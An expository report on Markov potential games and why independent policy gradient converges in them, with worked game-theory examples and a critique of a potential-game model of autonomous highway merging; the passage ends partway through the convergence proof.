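# Markov potential games and the limits of potential arguments for policy gradient in multi-agent reinforcement learning

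## Markov games, Nash equilibrium and one-shot potential games

A Markov potential game is a model of several agents acting over time in a shared environment, in which one common function tracks what any single agent gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. The model is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside each other. These programs often learn by policy gradient, in which each agent repeatedly estimates which small change in its behaviour would raise its own reward and makes that change. When several agents learn this way, each is trying to increase a different reward, and a change by one agent alters which changes would benefit the others. If the common function exists, however, the agents are all in effect trying to increase that same function. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential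 Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) uses this fact to prove that the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a joint behaviour from which no agent can gain much by changing its own behaviour alone.

The concept combines two older ones: the Markov game, which has states and time, and the potential game, in which everyone acts once.

### The Markov game

Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Game theorists still call it a "stochastic game", while reinforcement learning researchers call it a "Markov game".

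A Markov game has $n$ agents, a finite set of states $S$, and a finite set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\rho$. At every step, all agents see the current state $s$ and simultaneously choose actions, which form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ multiplies a reward delayed by $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is a repeated one-shot game.

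A stationary policy $\pi_i$ gives agent $i$'s action probabilities from the current state alone. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in each state, and stochastic otherwise. The agents randomise independently, so under the joint policy $\pi$ the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Stationary policies have no private memory, so an agent cannot punish another for an action taken ten steps ago unless the current state reflects that action.

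Agent $i$'s value is its expected discounted sum of rewards from a starting state:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_i(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r_i(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r_i(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s \,\big].$$

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average of this value over the starting distribution. One more quantity turns up in nearly every proof about these games, the state visitation distribution:

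$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\big[\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_0 = s) + \gamma\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_1 = s) + \gamma^2\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_2 = s) + \cdots\big].$$

It is the discounted share of time that the joint policy spends in state $s$, and the shares add up to 1. With it, the value becomes a weighted average of one-step rewards:

$$J_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r_i(s,a).$$

In this formula, an agent's policy affects the reward in each state directly, through $\pi(a \mid s)$, and also affects how often all agents visit each state, through $d^{\pi}$. One-shot games have only the direct effect.

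### Nash equilibrium

A unilateral deviation is a change of policy by one agent while all others keep theirs. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by a unilateral deviation, and an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no agent gains more than $\epsilon$. Leonardos and colleagues require the condition to hold from every starting state, whereas *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) averages the gain over the starting-state distribution $\rho$. The two versions agree for exact equilibria as long as play reaches every state with positive probability, but they can differ for approximate equilibria because a large gain from a rare starting state adds little to the average.

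An equilibrium is pure if every agent's policy is deterministic, and mixed otherwise. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better by 2 by showing the other side, so no pure equilibrium exists. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability 1/2. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner restricted to deterministic policies cannot represent this solution and will cycle through the four joint actions for as long as training lasts.

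Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi showed independently in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies if agents may randomise. Their theorem leaves open whether agents that start with other policies will ever reach an equilibrium by learning.

### Learning among other learners

If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ can treat those agents as part of the environment. Averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over their action probabilities gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which *Gradient play in stochastic games* calls agent $i$'s "averaged" process. An optimal policy in that process is a best response to the other agents' policies, and standard single-agent methods will find it.

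The averaging weights are the other agents' policies, so when those agents also learn, each update they make gives agent $i$ a different decision process. This happens even in a one-shot game such as the stag hunt. Two hunters each get 4 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 1, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting the stag gives an average of $1 + 3p$, which is more than 3 only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. When the partner's learning moves $p$ across two thirds, the best action changes even though the rules of the game stay the same.

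Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) contrasts it with single-agent learning, where converging to one fixed optimal strategy is enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed. Experience gathered under an earlier joint policy describes a decision process that no longer exists, so agent $i$ has to keep estimating from new play. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the problem is worse the less the agents know about each other's policies.

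Convergence proofs for single-agent learning do not apply when several agents learn at once, because the proofs assume fixed transition probabilities and rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that agents that learn as if alone may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they sometimes do well in practice. Potential games are a natural place to look for a convergence guarantee, because the learners share a fixed objective.

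### One-shot potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in their 1996 paper *Potential Games*. Take a one-shot game in which agent $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(a)$ from the joint action $a$, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The game is a potential game if there is one function $\Phi$ of the joint action such that, for every agent $i$, every switch by that agent from an action $b$ to an action $c$, and every choice $a_{-i}$ by the others,

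$$\Phi(c, a_{-i}) - \Phi(b, a_{-i}) = u_i(c, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

In an exact potential game, when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in that agent's payoff equals the change in the potential function $\Phi$. Weaker definitions require only that the two changes be proportional or have the same sign. In this report, "potential" without qualification means the exact version.

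The prisoner's dilemma shows what the definition does and does not require. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, with the payoffs below. *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses the same payoffs in a repeated version of the game.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Payoffs | Potential | Agent 1's dummy term | Agent 2's dummy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
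| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Defect, defect | −2, −2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |

We can check the potential one deviation at a time. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gains 1 by defecting, moving from −1 to 0, and the potential rises from 0 to 1. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gains 1 by defecting, moving from −3 to −2, and the potential rises from 1 to 2. The game is symmetric, so agent 2's deviations give the same numbers. Switching back to cooperation reverses the signs. The check also covers randomised choices, because expected payoffs and the expected potential are averages of these entries with the same weights.

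The last two columns come from rearranging the definition. Hold $a_{-i}$ fixed and let agent $i$ change its action: $u_i$ and $\Phi$ move by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. That difference can therefore depend only on what the others do, and every payoff in a potential game splits into

$$u_i(a) = \Phi(a) + U_i(a_{-i}).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the common part and $U_i$ is the dummy term. Agent 1's dummy term is −1 when agent 2 cooperates and −4 when agent 2 defects. This term can greatly affect agent 1's payoff, but agent 1's actions cannot change it. Conversely, any game whose payoffs split in this way is a potential game, because the dummy term cancels when an agent compares its own actions.

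A game can have a potential even if its agents don't want the same thing. The potential here is highest at mutual defection, where the payoffs add up to −4, and lowest at mutual cooperation, where they add up to −2. Each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. Only the gain appears in $\Phi$; the loss goes into the other agent's dummy term. Agents that climb this potential will therefore reach the lowest total payoff in the table. Mutual cooperation is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium only for $\epsilon \ge 1$. Agents fully share interests in the special case where they all have the same payoff function, so that $\Phi$ can be that function and every dummy term is zero.

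### Pure equilibria and congestion games

Every finite potential game has a pure Nash equilibrium. Since there are finitely many joint actions, some joint action maximizes the potential $\Phi$. At that joint action, no agent can raise $\Phi$ by changing only its own action, so no agent can raise its own payoff either.

The same reasoning gives a way to reach a pure equilibrium. If agents take turns switching to any action that increases their own reward, each switch raises $\Phi$, so no joint action can recur and the process must stop at a pure equilibrium. This equilibrium may not maximize $\Phi$. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with actions A and B in which the potential is 0 at (A, A), 2 at (A, B), 3 at (B, A) and −1 at (B, B). Both (A, B) and (B, A) are equilibria, and the starting point and the order of moves decide which one the agents reach. At (A, A) both agents want to switch,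 but if they do so simultaneously they land on (B, B), from which both want to switch back. A potential guarantees progress when agents move one at a time, but simultaneous moves need a further restriction, such as small steps.

Congestion games, introduced by Robert Rosenthal in 1973, are the classic examples of potential games. Agents choose among resources such as roads, and the payoff from using each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose three drivers can take road A, where each driver's travel time is 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, or road B, which always takes 25 minutes. If all three take A, each spends 30 minutes, so a driver who switches to B saves 5 minutes.

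Rosenthal's function adds up, for each road, the travel time with one user, then the time with two users, and so on up to the actual number. It starts at $10 + 20 + 30 = 60$ and falls to $10 + 20 + 25 = 55$ after the move, the same 5 minutes that the driver saves. Its negative is a potential because a driver who changes road removes the last term of one road's sum, which is their old travel time, and adds their new travel time to another's. Total driving time, a different quantity, falls from 90 to 65 minutes. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game.

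### The closed-path test

To prove that a game has no potential, it is enough to find a loop of deviations whose gains do not sum to zero. In such a loop, agents deviate one at a time until play returns to the joint action where it began, and each step counts only the gain of the agent that moved. If a potential $\Phi$ exists, the gains sum to the total change in $\Phi$ around the loop, which is zero.

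In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents start by cooperating. Agent 1 defects and gains 1, then agent 2 defects and gains 1, going from −3 to −2. Agent 1 returns to cooperation and loses 1, then agent 2 returns and loses 1. These changes sum to zero, as a potential requires. In matching pennies, if both agents start with heads and the current loser switches each time, four switches bring them back to two heads. Each switch gains the agent who makes it 2, so the changes sum to 8 and the game cannot have a potential.

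For one-shot games, the test also works in the other direction. If every loop sums to zero, all paths between the same two joint actions give the same total gain, so one can set $\Phi$ to 0 at any joint action and find its value elsewhere by adding up gains along a path. Monderer and Shapley showed that it is enough to check loops of four steps, in which two agents change their actions in turn and then change back in the same order, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Two agents with ten actions each have 2,025 such loops to check.

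*Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) gives another criterion that helps explain these results. It splits a game into component games, each with a set of "active" players whose choices affect the payoffs in that component. The game has a potential exactly when the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of those shared payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, the component with both players active is zero, because defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other does. Matching pennies consists only of that component, and the two players' payoffs in it are opposite, so the game has no potential.

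In a Markov game, policies take the place of actions, and long-run values take the place of payoffs. Each loop is therefore a sequence of joint policies, and each gain includes the deviation's effects on later states.

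## Which Markov games have a potential function

Leonardos and colleagues call a Markov game a Markov potential game if every state $s$ has a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy such that

$$V_i^{\pi'}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi)$$

for every agent $i$ and every two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s policy. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of the other agents, which are the same in both. The function may differ from one starting state to another, but all agents share it. Averaging both sides over the starting distribution $\rho$ gives the same equation for $J_i$ and the averaged potential $\Phi_\rho(\pi) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\Phi_s(\pi)$.

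This asks for much more than the one-shot definition, because one deviation can change an agent's behaviour in every state at once.

The condition is also harder to check than in a one-shot game. There, checking the entries of the payoff table is enough, because the payoff of a randomised choice is the average of the payoffs of its options, weighted by their probabilities. Values in a Markov game do not average in this way. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step it spends in a state and nothing elsewhere, and after each step it stays with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves for good. Its value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 1 if the agent always leaves and 10 if it always stays, but only about 1.8 if it stays half the time, far below the midpoint of 5.5.

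### Splitting each value into a common part and a dummy term

The split into a common part and a dummy term carries over by the same argument as in one-shot games. With the starting state and the other agents' policies fixed, any change in agent $i$'s policy moves $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ and $\Phi_s(\pi)$ by the same amount, so the difference between them depends only on the others' policies. Call this difference $U_{i,s}(\pi_{-i})$. Then

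$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \Phi_s(\pi) + U_{i,s}(\pi_{-i}).$$

The converse carries over too, so a Markov game is a Markov potential game exactly when such a split exists.

With two agents, subtracting agent 2's value from agent 1's removes $\Phi_s$ and leaves $U_{1,s}(\pi_2) - U_{2,s}(\pi_1)$. So a potential exists exactly when the difference between the two values is a function of agent 1's policy plus a function of agent 2's policy. The agents may interact in complicated ways, but the interaction has to affect both values equally.

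In a one-shot game, the dummy term is the part of an agent's payoff that depends only on the other agents' actions in a single round. In a Markov game, the term covers the whole course of play, and the agent must be unable to change its total even by steering the game into other states.

### A narrower definition

*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses a stricter definition, which it credits to Macua, Zazo and Zazo (2018). There must be a function $\phi(s,a)$ of the state and joint action, like a reward function, whose expected discounted sum is the potential:

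$$\Phi_s(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Leonardos and colleagues' definition allows $\Phi_s$ to be any function of the joint policy. The stricter requirement is that $\Phi_s(\pi)$, minus the discounted average of the potential at the next state, equals an average of fixed numbers $\phi(s,a)$ weighted by the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$.

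Every game that meets the narrower definition also meets the broader one. Neither paper gives a game that meets only the broader definition, and every sufficient condition below gives a potential of the narrower kind. The difference has therefore mattered little for known examples, though the narrower definition makes some proofs shorter.

### Why a deterministic equilibrium exists

Every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which all policies are deterministic. In a one-shot potential game, the joint action with the highest potential is such an equilibrium. A Markov game has infinitely many joint policies, and the potential may reach its maximum at one where some agents randomise. Leonardos and colleagues start from such a maximum and remove the randomness one agent at a time.

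Let $\rho$ be a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability. Any joint policy can be reached from a fixed one by changing the $n$ agents' policies one at a time. Each change shifts the potential $\Phi_\rho$ by a difference in values, and values vary continuously with the policies, so $\Phi_\rho$ is continuous. The set of joint policies is closed and bounded, so $\Phi_\rho$ reaches a maximum at some joint policy $\pi^*$.

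No unilateral deviation from $\pi^*$ can raise $\Phi_\rho$, so none can raise the deviating agent's average value $J_i$. An agent cannot gain from any particular starting state either. With the others' policies fixed, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state. If the agent could gain from one starting state, switching to that policy would raise its value there without lowering it anywhere else. This would raise $J_i$, which is impossible, so $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

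Now suppose that agent $i$ randomises at $\pi^*$. Replace its policy with the deterministic optimal policy from the same decision process:

1. Agent $i$ was already playing a best response, so its value stays the same.
2. By the definition of the potential, $\Phi_\rho$ also stays the same, which means it is still at its maximum.
3. The new joint policy is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and one fewer agent randomises.

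After at most $n$ replacements, no agent randomises.

The replacement may change the other agents' values, because agent $i$'s policy enters their dummy terms. But it cannot make a deviation profitable for them, since any profitable deviation would raise $\Phi_\rho$ above its maximum. Without a potential, the replacement can make a deviation profitable. In matching pennies, each player is indifferent between heads and tails when the other randomises evenly, so the first player can switch to always showing heads without lowering their expected payoff. The second player then gains by switching to always showing tails.

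*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a more direct proof under the narrower definition. A central planner who picks the joint action in each state and receives $\phi(s,a)$ as a reward faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic rule $a^*(s)$ is optimal. Separate agents can carry out this rule without coordinating, because each plays its own component of $a^*(s)$. The planner could also have used any joint policy of independent agents, so no such policy gives a higher $\Phi$ than $a^*$, and no single agent can raise $\Phi$ by deviating.

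The theorem also gives a way to rule out a potential. A Markov game with no deterministic equilibrium is not a Markov potential game.

### Conditions that guarantee a potential

The simplest case is identical rewards. If every agent receives the same $r(s,a)$, all agents have the same value, that value is the potential, and every dummy term is zero. This holds for any transitions, because when an agent's actions change which states are visited, every agent's value changes by the same amount. The same potential still works if agent $i$ receives an extra constant reward $c_i$ at every step, because this adds $c_i/(1-\gamma)$ to that agent's value under every joint policy.

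When rewards differ, a natural place to start is a state-wise potential game, in which the immediate rewards in each state form a one-shot potential game. Each reward then splits into $r_i(s,a) = \phi_s(a) + u_{i,s}(a_{-i})$, and summing over time gives

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_{s_t}(a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t u_{i,s_t}(a_{-i,t})\Big],$$

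where play starts in $s$. The sum of the $\phi$ terms is common to all agents and is the obvious candidate for the potential. The sum of the $u$ terms is the difficulty. In any given state, agent $i$ cannot alter $u_{i,s}$, but its actions may alter which states come up, and so which of these terms it collects. This is how a state-wise potential game can fail to be a Markov potential game.

Constants that don't affect incentives in a one-shot game can also affect them in a Markov game. Suppose that both agents receive a bonus of 5 in some state whatever they do. In a one-shot game, the bonus can go into either $\phi_s$ or each agent's dummy term, because no deviation changes it. In a Markov game, the agents may be able to reach that state more often, so the bonus has to go into $\phi_s$ for the potential to include its effect. If only one agent receives the bonus, putting it into $\phi_s$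 would distort the other agent's incentives.

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions, C1 and C2, under which the sum of the $u$ terms is a dummy term.

Under **C1**, the next state depends only on the current state, so $P(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s)$. An agent's policy therefore doesn't affect which states arise, and the $u$ terms depend only on the other agents' actions in those states.

Suppose the three drivers choose between road A and road B each day, and each day is dry or wet with equal probability. Road A takes 10 minutes per car on it when dry and 15 when wet, and road B always takes 25 minutes. If all three drivers use A on wet days, each spends 45 minutes, so one who switches to B on those days saves 20 minutes each time. Rosenthal's sum for a wet day also falls by 20, from $15+30+45 = 90$ to $15+30+25 = 70$. The driver's choice does not affect the weather, so the discounted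 total multiplies both changes by the same number. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and half the days wet, that number is 10, so the driver's discounted travel time and the discounted Rosenthal sum both fall by 200 minutes.

C1 is easy to check, but it removes most of what distinguishes a Markov game from a series of one-shot games. Actions have no delayed consequences, so an agent can choose its best action in each state separately. *Gradient play in stochastic games*, which proves the same result, describes such a game as merely a collection of potential games.

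**C2 (gradient condition on dummy terms).** Here agents may affect the transitions. Let $D_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted sum of $u$ terms from some starting state. For every state and every starting state, the derivatives of $D_i$ with respect to the probabilities that agent $i$ gives to its actions in that state must all equal the same number $c$.

The condition works because an agent's action probabilities in a state always add up to 1. If the agent moves 0.2 of probability from one action to another, the first-order change in $D_i$ is $-0.2c + 0.2c = 0$. The same holds for any other reallocation. The derivative of $D_i$ is therefore zero along the straight line between any two policies of agent $i$, so $D_i$ has the same value at both ends. This means $D_i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s policy, as a dummy term requires.

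C2 includes C1 and identical rewards as special cases. But it nearly restates what one wants to prove, because $D_i$ is independent of agent $i$'s policy exactly when the derivatives are equal. A modeller can check C1 directly from the rewards and transitions, but checking C2 requires working out a long-run sum for every joint policy. Leonardos and colleagues themselves call such conditions restrictive because they exclude some very simple games in which the agents' interests are broadly aligned.

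### A zero-sum state inside a Markov potential game

Both C1 and C2 assume that the game is a potential game at every state. Leonardos and colleagues show that a Markov potential game need not satisfy this assumption. In one state of their example, the immediate rewards are those of matching pennies, which has no potential function.

Play in the example goes through three stages:

1. In state $s_0$, two agents play matching pennies for stakes of 1, and agent 1 wins if the coins match.
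2. The game moves to a state that records the two coins. The agents have no choice there. Each receives the reward that the *other* agent received in $s_0$, divided by $\gamma$.
3. The game moves to $s_1$, where the agents play an ordinary two-action potential game. It then returns to $s_0$ with probability $p_0$ and otherwise stays in $s_1$.

If the coins match, agent 1 receives 1 immediately and $-1/\gamma$ one step later. Discounting multiplies the later reward by $\gamma$, so it is worth −1, and the total is zero. The total is also zero for agent 2, and for both agents when the coins differ. The choice of coin therefore does not affect either agent's value, even though the immediate rewards directly conflict.

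What remains is the game in $s_1$. If $p_0$ is a fixed number, agent $i$'s value from $s_1$ is its expected one-step reward there multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-p_0) - \gamma^3 p_0}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, the multiplier is about 5.4. It is the same for both agents and under every policy, so multiplying the one-shot potential of $s_1$ by 5.4 gives a potential for the whole game from that state. From $s_0$, two steps earlier, the multiplier is $\gamma^2$ times as large, or about 4.4. This potential is a discounted sum of a function $\phi(s,a)$, so the example meets the narrower definition too.

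The same construction can reverse the incentives of a one-shot game. If $s_0$ contains the prisoner's dilemma instead of matching pennies, each agent's total for the first two stages is the sum of both agents' payoffs: −2 if both cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both defect. The one-shot potential is highest at mutual defection, but the potential of the Markov game favours mutual cooperation. The immediate rewards in a state therefore do not determine even the direction in which the long-run potential increases there.

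The example depends on the discounted later reward exactly cancelling the earlier one. If the later reward were not divided by $\gamma$, agent 1's total when the coins match would be $1 - \gamma$, and agent 2's would be the negative of that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agents would be playing matching pennies for stakes of 0.1. Matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium, so the whole Markov game would have no potential.

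If the agents' actions in $s_1$ affect the return probability $p_0$, the multiplier changes with their policies, and Leonardos and colleagues do not settle whether a potential still exists.

The paper also describes a version that needs no special state for the later reward. The agents play a second round with their roles reversed but cannot tell the two rounds apart, so their policies must be the same in both. This version has a potential function only because the agents cannot distinguish the rounds.

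### Resource and communication models

Most of these examples come from theory, but *Gradient play in stochastic games* cites earlier work on applications with continuous states and actions. These include a "fish war" over a shared stock, a game about managing a lake, and medium access control, in which several users transmit over one wireless channel.

The medium access model shows how an applied reward can contain a hidden potential. Each user chooses how much power to transmit with, which drains its battery in proportion. Part of its reward is a data rate that rises with its own signal and falls with interference from the others. If $g_i$ is the strength of user $i$'s signal, the data rate is

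$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{g_i}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} g_j}\Big) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j} g_j\Big) - \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} g_j\Big).$$

With two users whose signals are 3 and 4, the first user's rate is $\log(8/5)$, or $\log 8 - \log 5$. The $\log 8$ term is common to both users, and the $\log 5$ term depends only on the second user's signal. The rest of each user's reward is proportional to its own battery level, and the potential sums this part over all users. For the whole Markov game to have this potential, each user's policy must respond only to its own battery level, so that no user can influence what the others later do.

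Such cases are uncommon. *Gradient play in stochastic games* calls the definition "admittedly rather strong and difficult to verify" for general Markov games. Guo and colleagues write in *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) that few real-world examples can be proved to have a potential.

### An application to driving

Yan and Liu (2026) attempt to supply one in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They study a forced merge, in which a vehicle on a ramp has to join a lane of traffic before the ramp ends. The game has nine agents: the merging vehicle, the four vehicles ahead of it in the target lane and the four behind. Each agent chooses its own acceleration.

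Their theorem makes two assumptions about rewards and one about dynamics:

- Part of a vehicle's reward depends only on its own state and action. In the merge, this part penalises departures from 15 metres per second and strong acceleration.
- The rest is a sum of terms for pairs of vehicles, and both vehicles in a pair receive the same term. These terms penalise a short time to collision within a lane, and arriving at the merging point at nearly the same time as a vehicle from the other lane.
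- A vehicle's next position and speed depend only on its own current state and action. No vehicle's action moves another vehicle.

The proposed $\phi$ adds up all the individual terms and counts each pair once. With three vehicles, let $q_i$ be vehicle $i$'s own term and $q_{ij}$ the term for a pair. Vehicle 1's reward is $q_1 + q_{12} + q_{13}$, and

$$\phi = q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_{12} + q_{13} + q_{23}.$$

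The difference between them is $q_2 + q_3 + q_{23}$, which involves only vehicles 2 and 3. If vehicle 1 cannot affect how those two drive, the difference is a dummy term and the discounted sum of $\phi$ is a potential.

The reward assumptions let each vehicle have its own preferences about speed and comfort, which a model with identical rewards does not allow. But they exclude asymmetric interactions. For example, a cyclist has more to lose than a lorry driver if they collide, and a driver with right of way may care less about a narrow gap than the driver who has to yield. Yan and Liu also let vehicle $i$ put a weight $\beta_{ij}$ on its term with vehicle $j$. Their potential includes only one weight per pair, so the result requires $\beta_{ij} = \beta_{ji}$, although the theorem does not state this.

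The assumption about dynamics excludes any physical effect of one vehicle on another, so collisions violate it. In training, a collision between any two vehicles ends the episode for all nine, so one vehicle's action can cut off the rewards of vehicles far from the crash.

More seriously, the proof relies on the claim that the other vehicles' trajectories stay the same when one vehicle acts differently. This is true if the others do not react, but the trained policy takes as input the distance and relative speed of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. If one vehicle brakes, the vehicle behind it will probably brake too and end up further from its desired speed. That loss lowers the proposed potential but is not part of the first vehicle's reward, so the potential and the reward no longer change by the same amount. Some other function might still be a potential for this game, but the theorem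 does not provide one.

The experiments show that the method can produce good driving. Yan and Liu compared it with a policy that learned to merge while the surrounding vehicles followed fixed driving rules. They ran 500 simulated merges against each kind of surrounding traffic, and 100 merges using traffic recorded on the I-80 motorway in the United States. The collision counts are averages over five training runs, so they need not be whole numbers.

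| Measure | Policy trained on the potential | Policy trained alone | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 500 simulated merges, others follow driving rules | 0 | 0 | – |
| Collisions in 500 simulated merges, others keep a constant speed | 15.4 | 15.6 | – |
| Collisions in 100 merges with recorded traffic | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Average smallest distance to another vehicle, recorded traffic (metres) | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
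| Average speed, recorded traffic (metres per second) | 7.1 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

These results are weak evidence that the game has a potential. None of the measurements tests whether a vehicle could gain by deviating, or whether its gain would match the change in $\Phi$. Yan and Liu also computed the proposed potential and trained one network, shared by all nine vehicles, to increase it directly, so the vehicles did not learn independently. This in effect gives the vehicles a common objective, which can produce careful driving whether or not the original game has a potential.

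In a follow-up, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) keep the same reward design and look for a starting policy that adapts quickly to how aggressive the surrounding drivers are. Each vehicle's network now takes the positions and speeds of all the other vehicles as input, so the setup is further from the case the original proof covers.

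Yan and colleagues also prove that choosing starting policies is a potential game if every task is a Markov potential game and each agent adapts without regard to the others' policies. The potential is the average, over tasks, of the potential after adaptation. The result does not apply to their own method, which adapts by gradient steps. An agent's gradient depends on the others' policies, so when one agent changes its starting policy, the others adapt differently.

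## Why independent policy gradient converges when a potential exists

In independent policy gradient, each agent stores its policy as a table with one probability for every action in every state. All agents repeatedly make the same kind of update at the same time:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_i\big(\pi_i^{(t)} + \eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi^{(t)})\big).$$

Agent $i$ moves its table a small step, with step size $\eta$, in the direction that raises its own value fastest. The result usually isn't a table of valid probabilities, so the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_i$ replaces it with the nearest table that is. An agent doesn't need to know the other agents' rewards or that a potential exists.

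Leonardos and colleagues prove that in a Markov potential game these updates reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. *Gradient play in stochastic games*, written in parallel, proves nearly the same result. Both proofs have the same five steps, and only the last step works without a potential.

| Step | Claim | Without a potential |
|---|---|---|
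| 1 | Each agent's gradient of its own value is its part of the gradient of $\Phi$ | Fails |
| 2 | The agents' separate updates add up to one projected ascent step on $\Phi$ | Fails, though the projection still separates by agent |
| 3 | $\Phi$ is smooth, so small steps never lower it | No $\Phi$ to raise |
| 4 | $\Phi$ is bounded, so some joint policy along the way is nearly stationary | No $\Phi$ to bound |
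| 5 | A nearly stationary joint policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium | Holds if play reaches every state |

### The policy gradient formula

Let $\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward if it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and follows its usual policy afterwards, while the other agents follow theirs throughout. For policies stored as tables, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J_i(\pi)}{\partial \pi_i(a_i \mid s)} = \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i).$$

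The first factor is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$, and the second is the action's value there. Changing the policy also changes how often play visits each state, but the formula has no separate term for this because $\bar Q_i$ already includes the later consequences of an action.

We can check the formula on the agent from the previous section that earns 1 at each step in a state and stays with probability $p$. Its value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$, which has derivative $\gamma/(1-\gamma p)^2$, or about 2.98 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$. The formula multiplies the expected discounted number of visits, 1.82, by how much more staying is worth than leaving, 1.64, which also gives 2.98.

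*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) points out that many leading methods for discounted problems depart from this formula by sampling states from a distribution other than $d^{\pi}$. For policies stored as tables, the mismatch multiplies every agent's gradient in a given state by the same positive number, so small enough steps still raise a shared potential. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so reweighting the states can change the direction of the update.

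### One ascent step on a shared function

Step 1 follows from the split of each value into a common part and a dummy term, $J_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + U_i(\pi_{-i})$, where $\Phi$ and $U_i$ are averages over the starting distribution. The dummy term does not depend on agent $i$'s policy, so its derivative with respect to that policy is zero. Therefore

$$\nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi) = \nabla_{\pi_i} \Phi(\pi).$$

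In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 defect. Agent 1's expected payoff is $-1 + x - 2y$, agent 2's is $-1 + y - 2x$, and the potential is $x + y$. Agent 1's payoff has gradient $(1, -2)$ and agent 2's has $(-2, 1)$, so changing either policy to raise one agent's payoff lowers the other's. But each agent controls only its own policy and uses only the derivative with respect to that policy. Together, these two derivatives form $(1, 1)$, the gradient of the potential.

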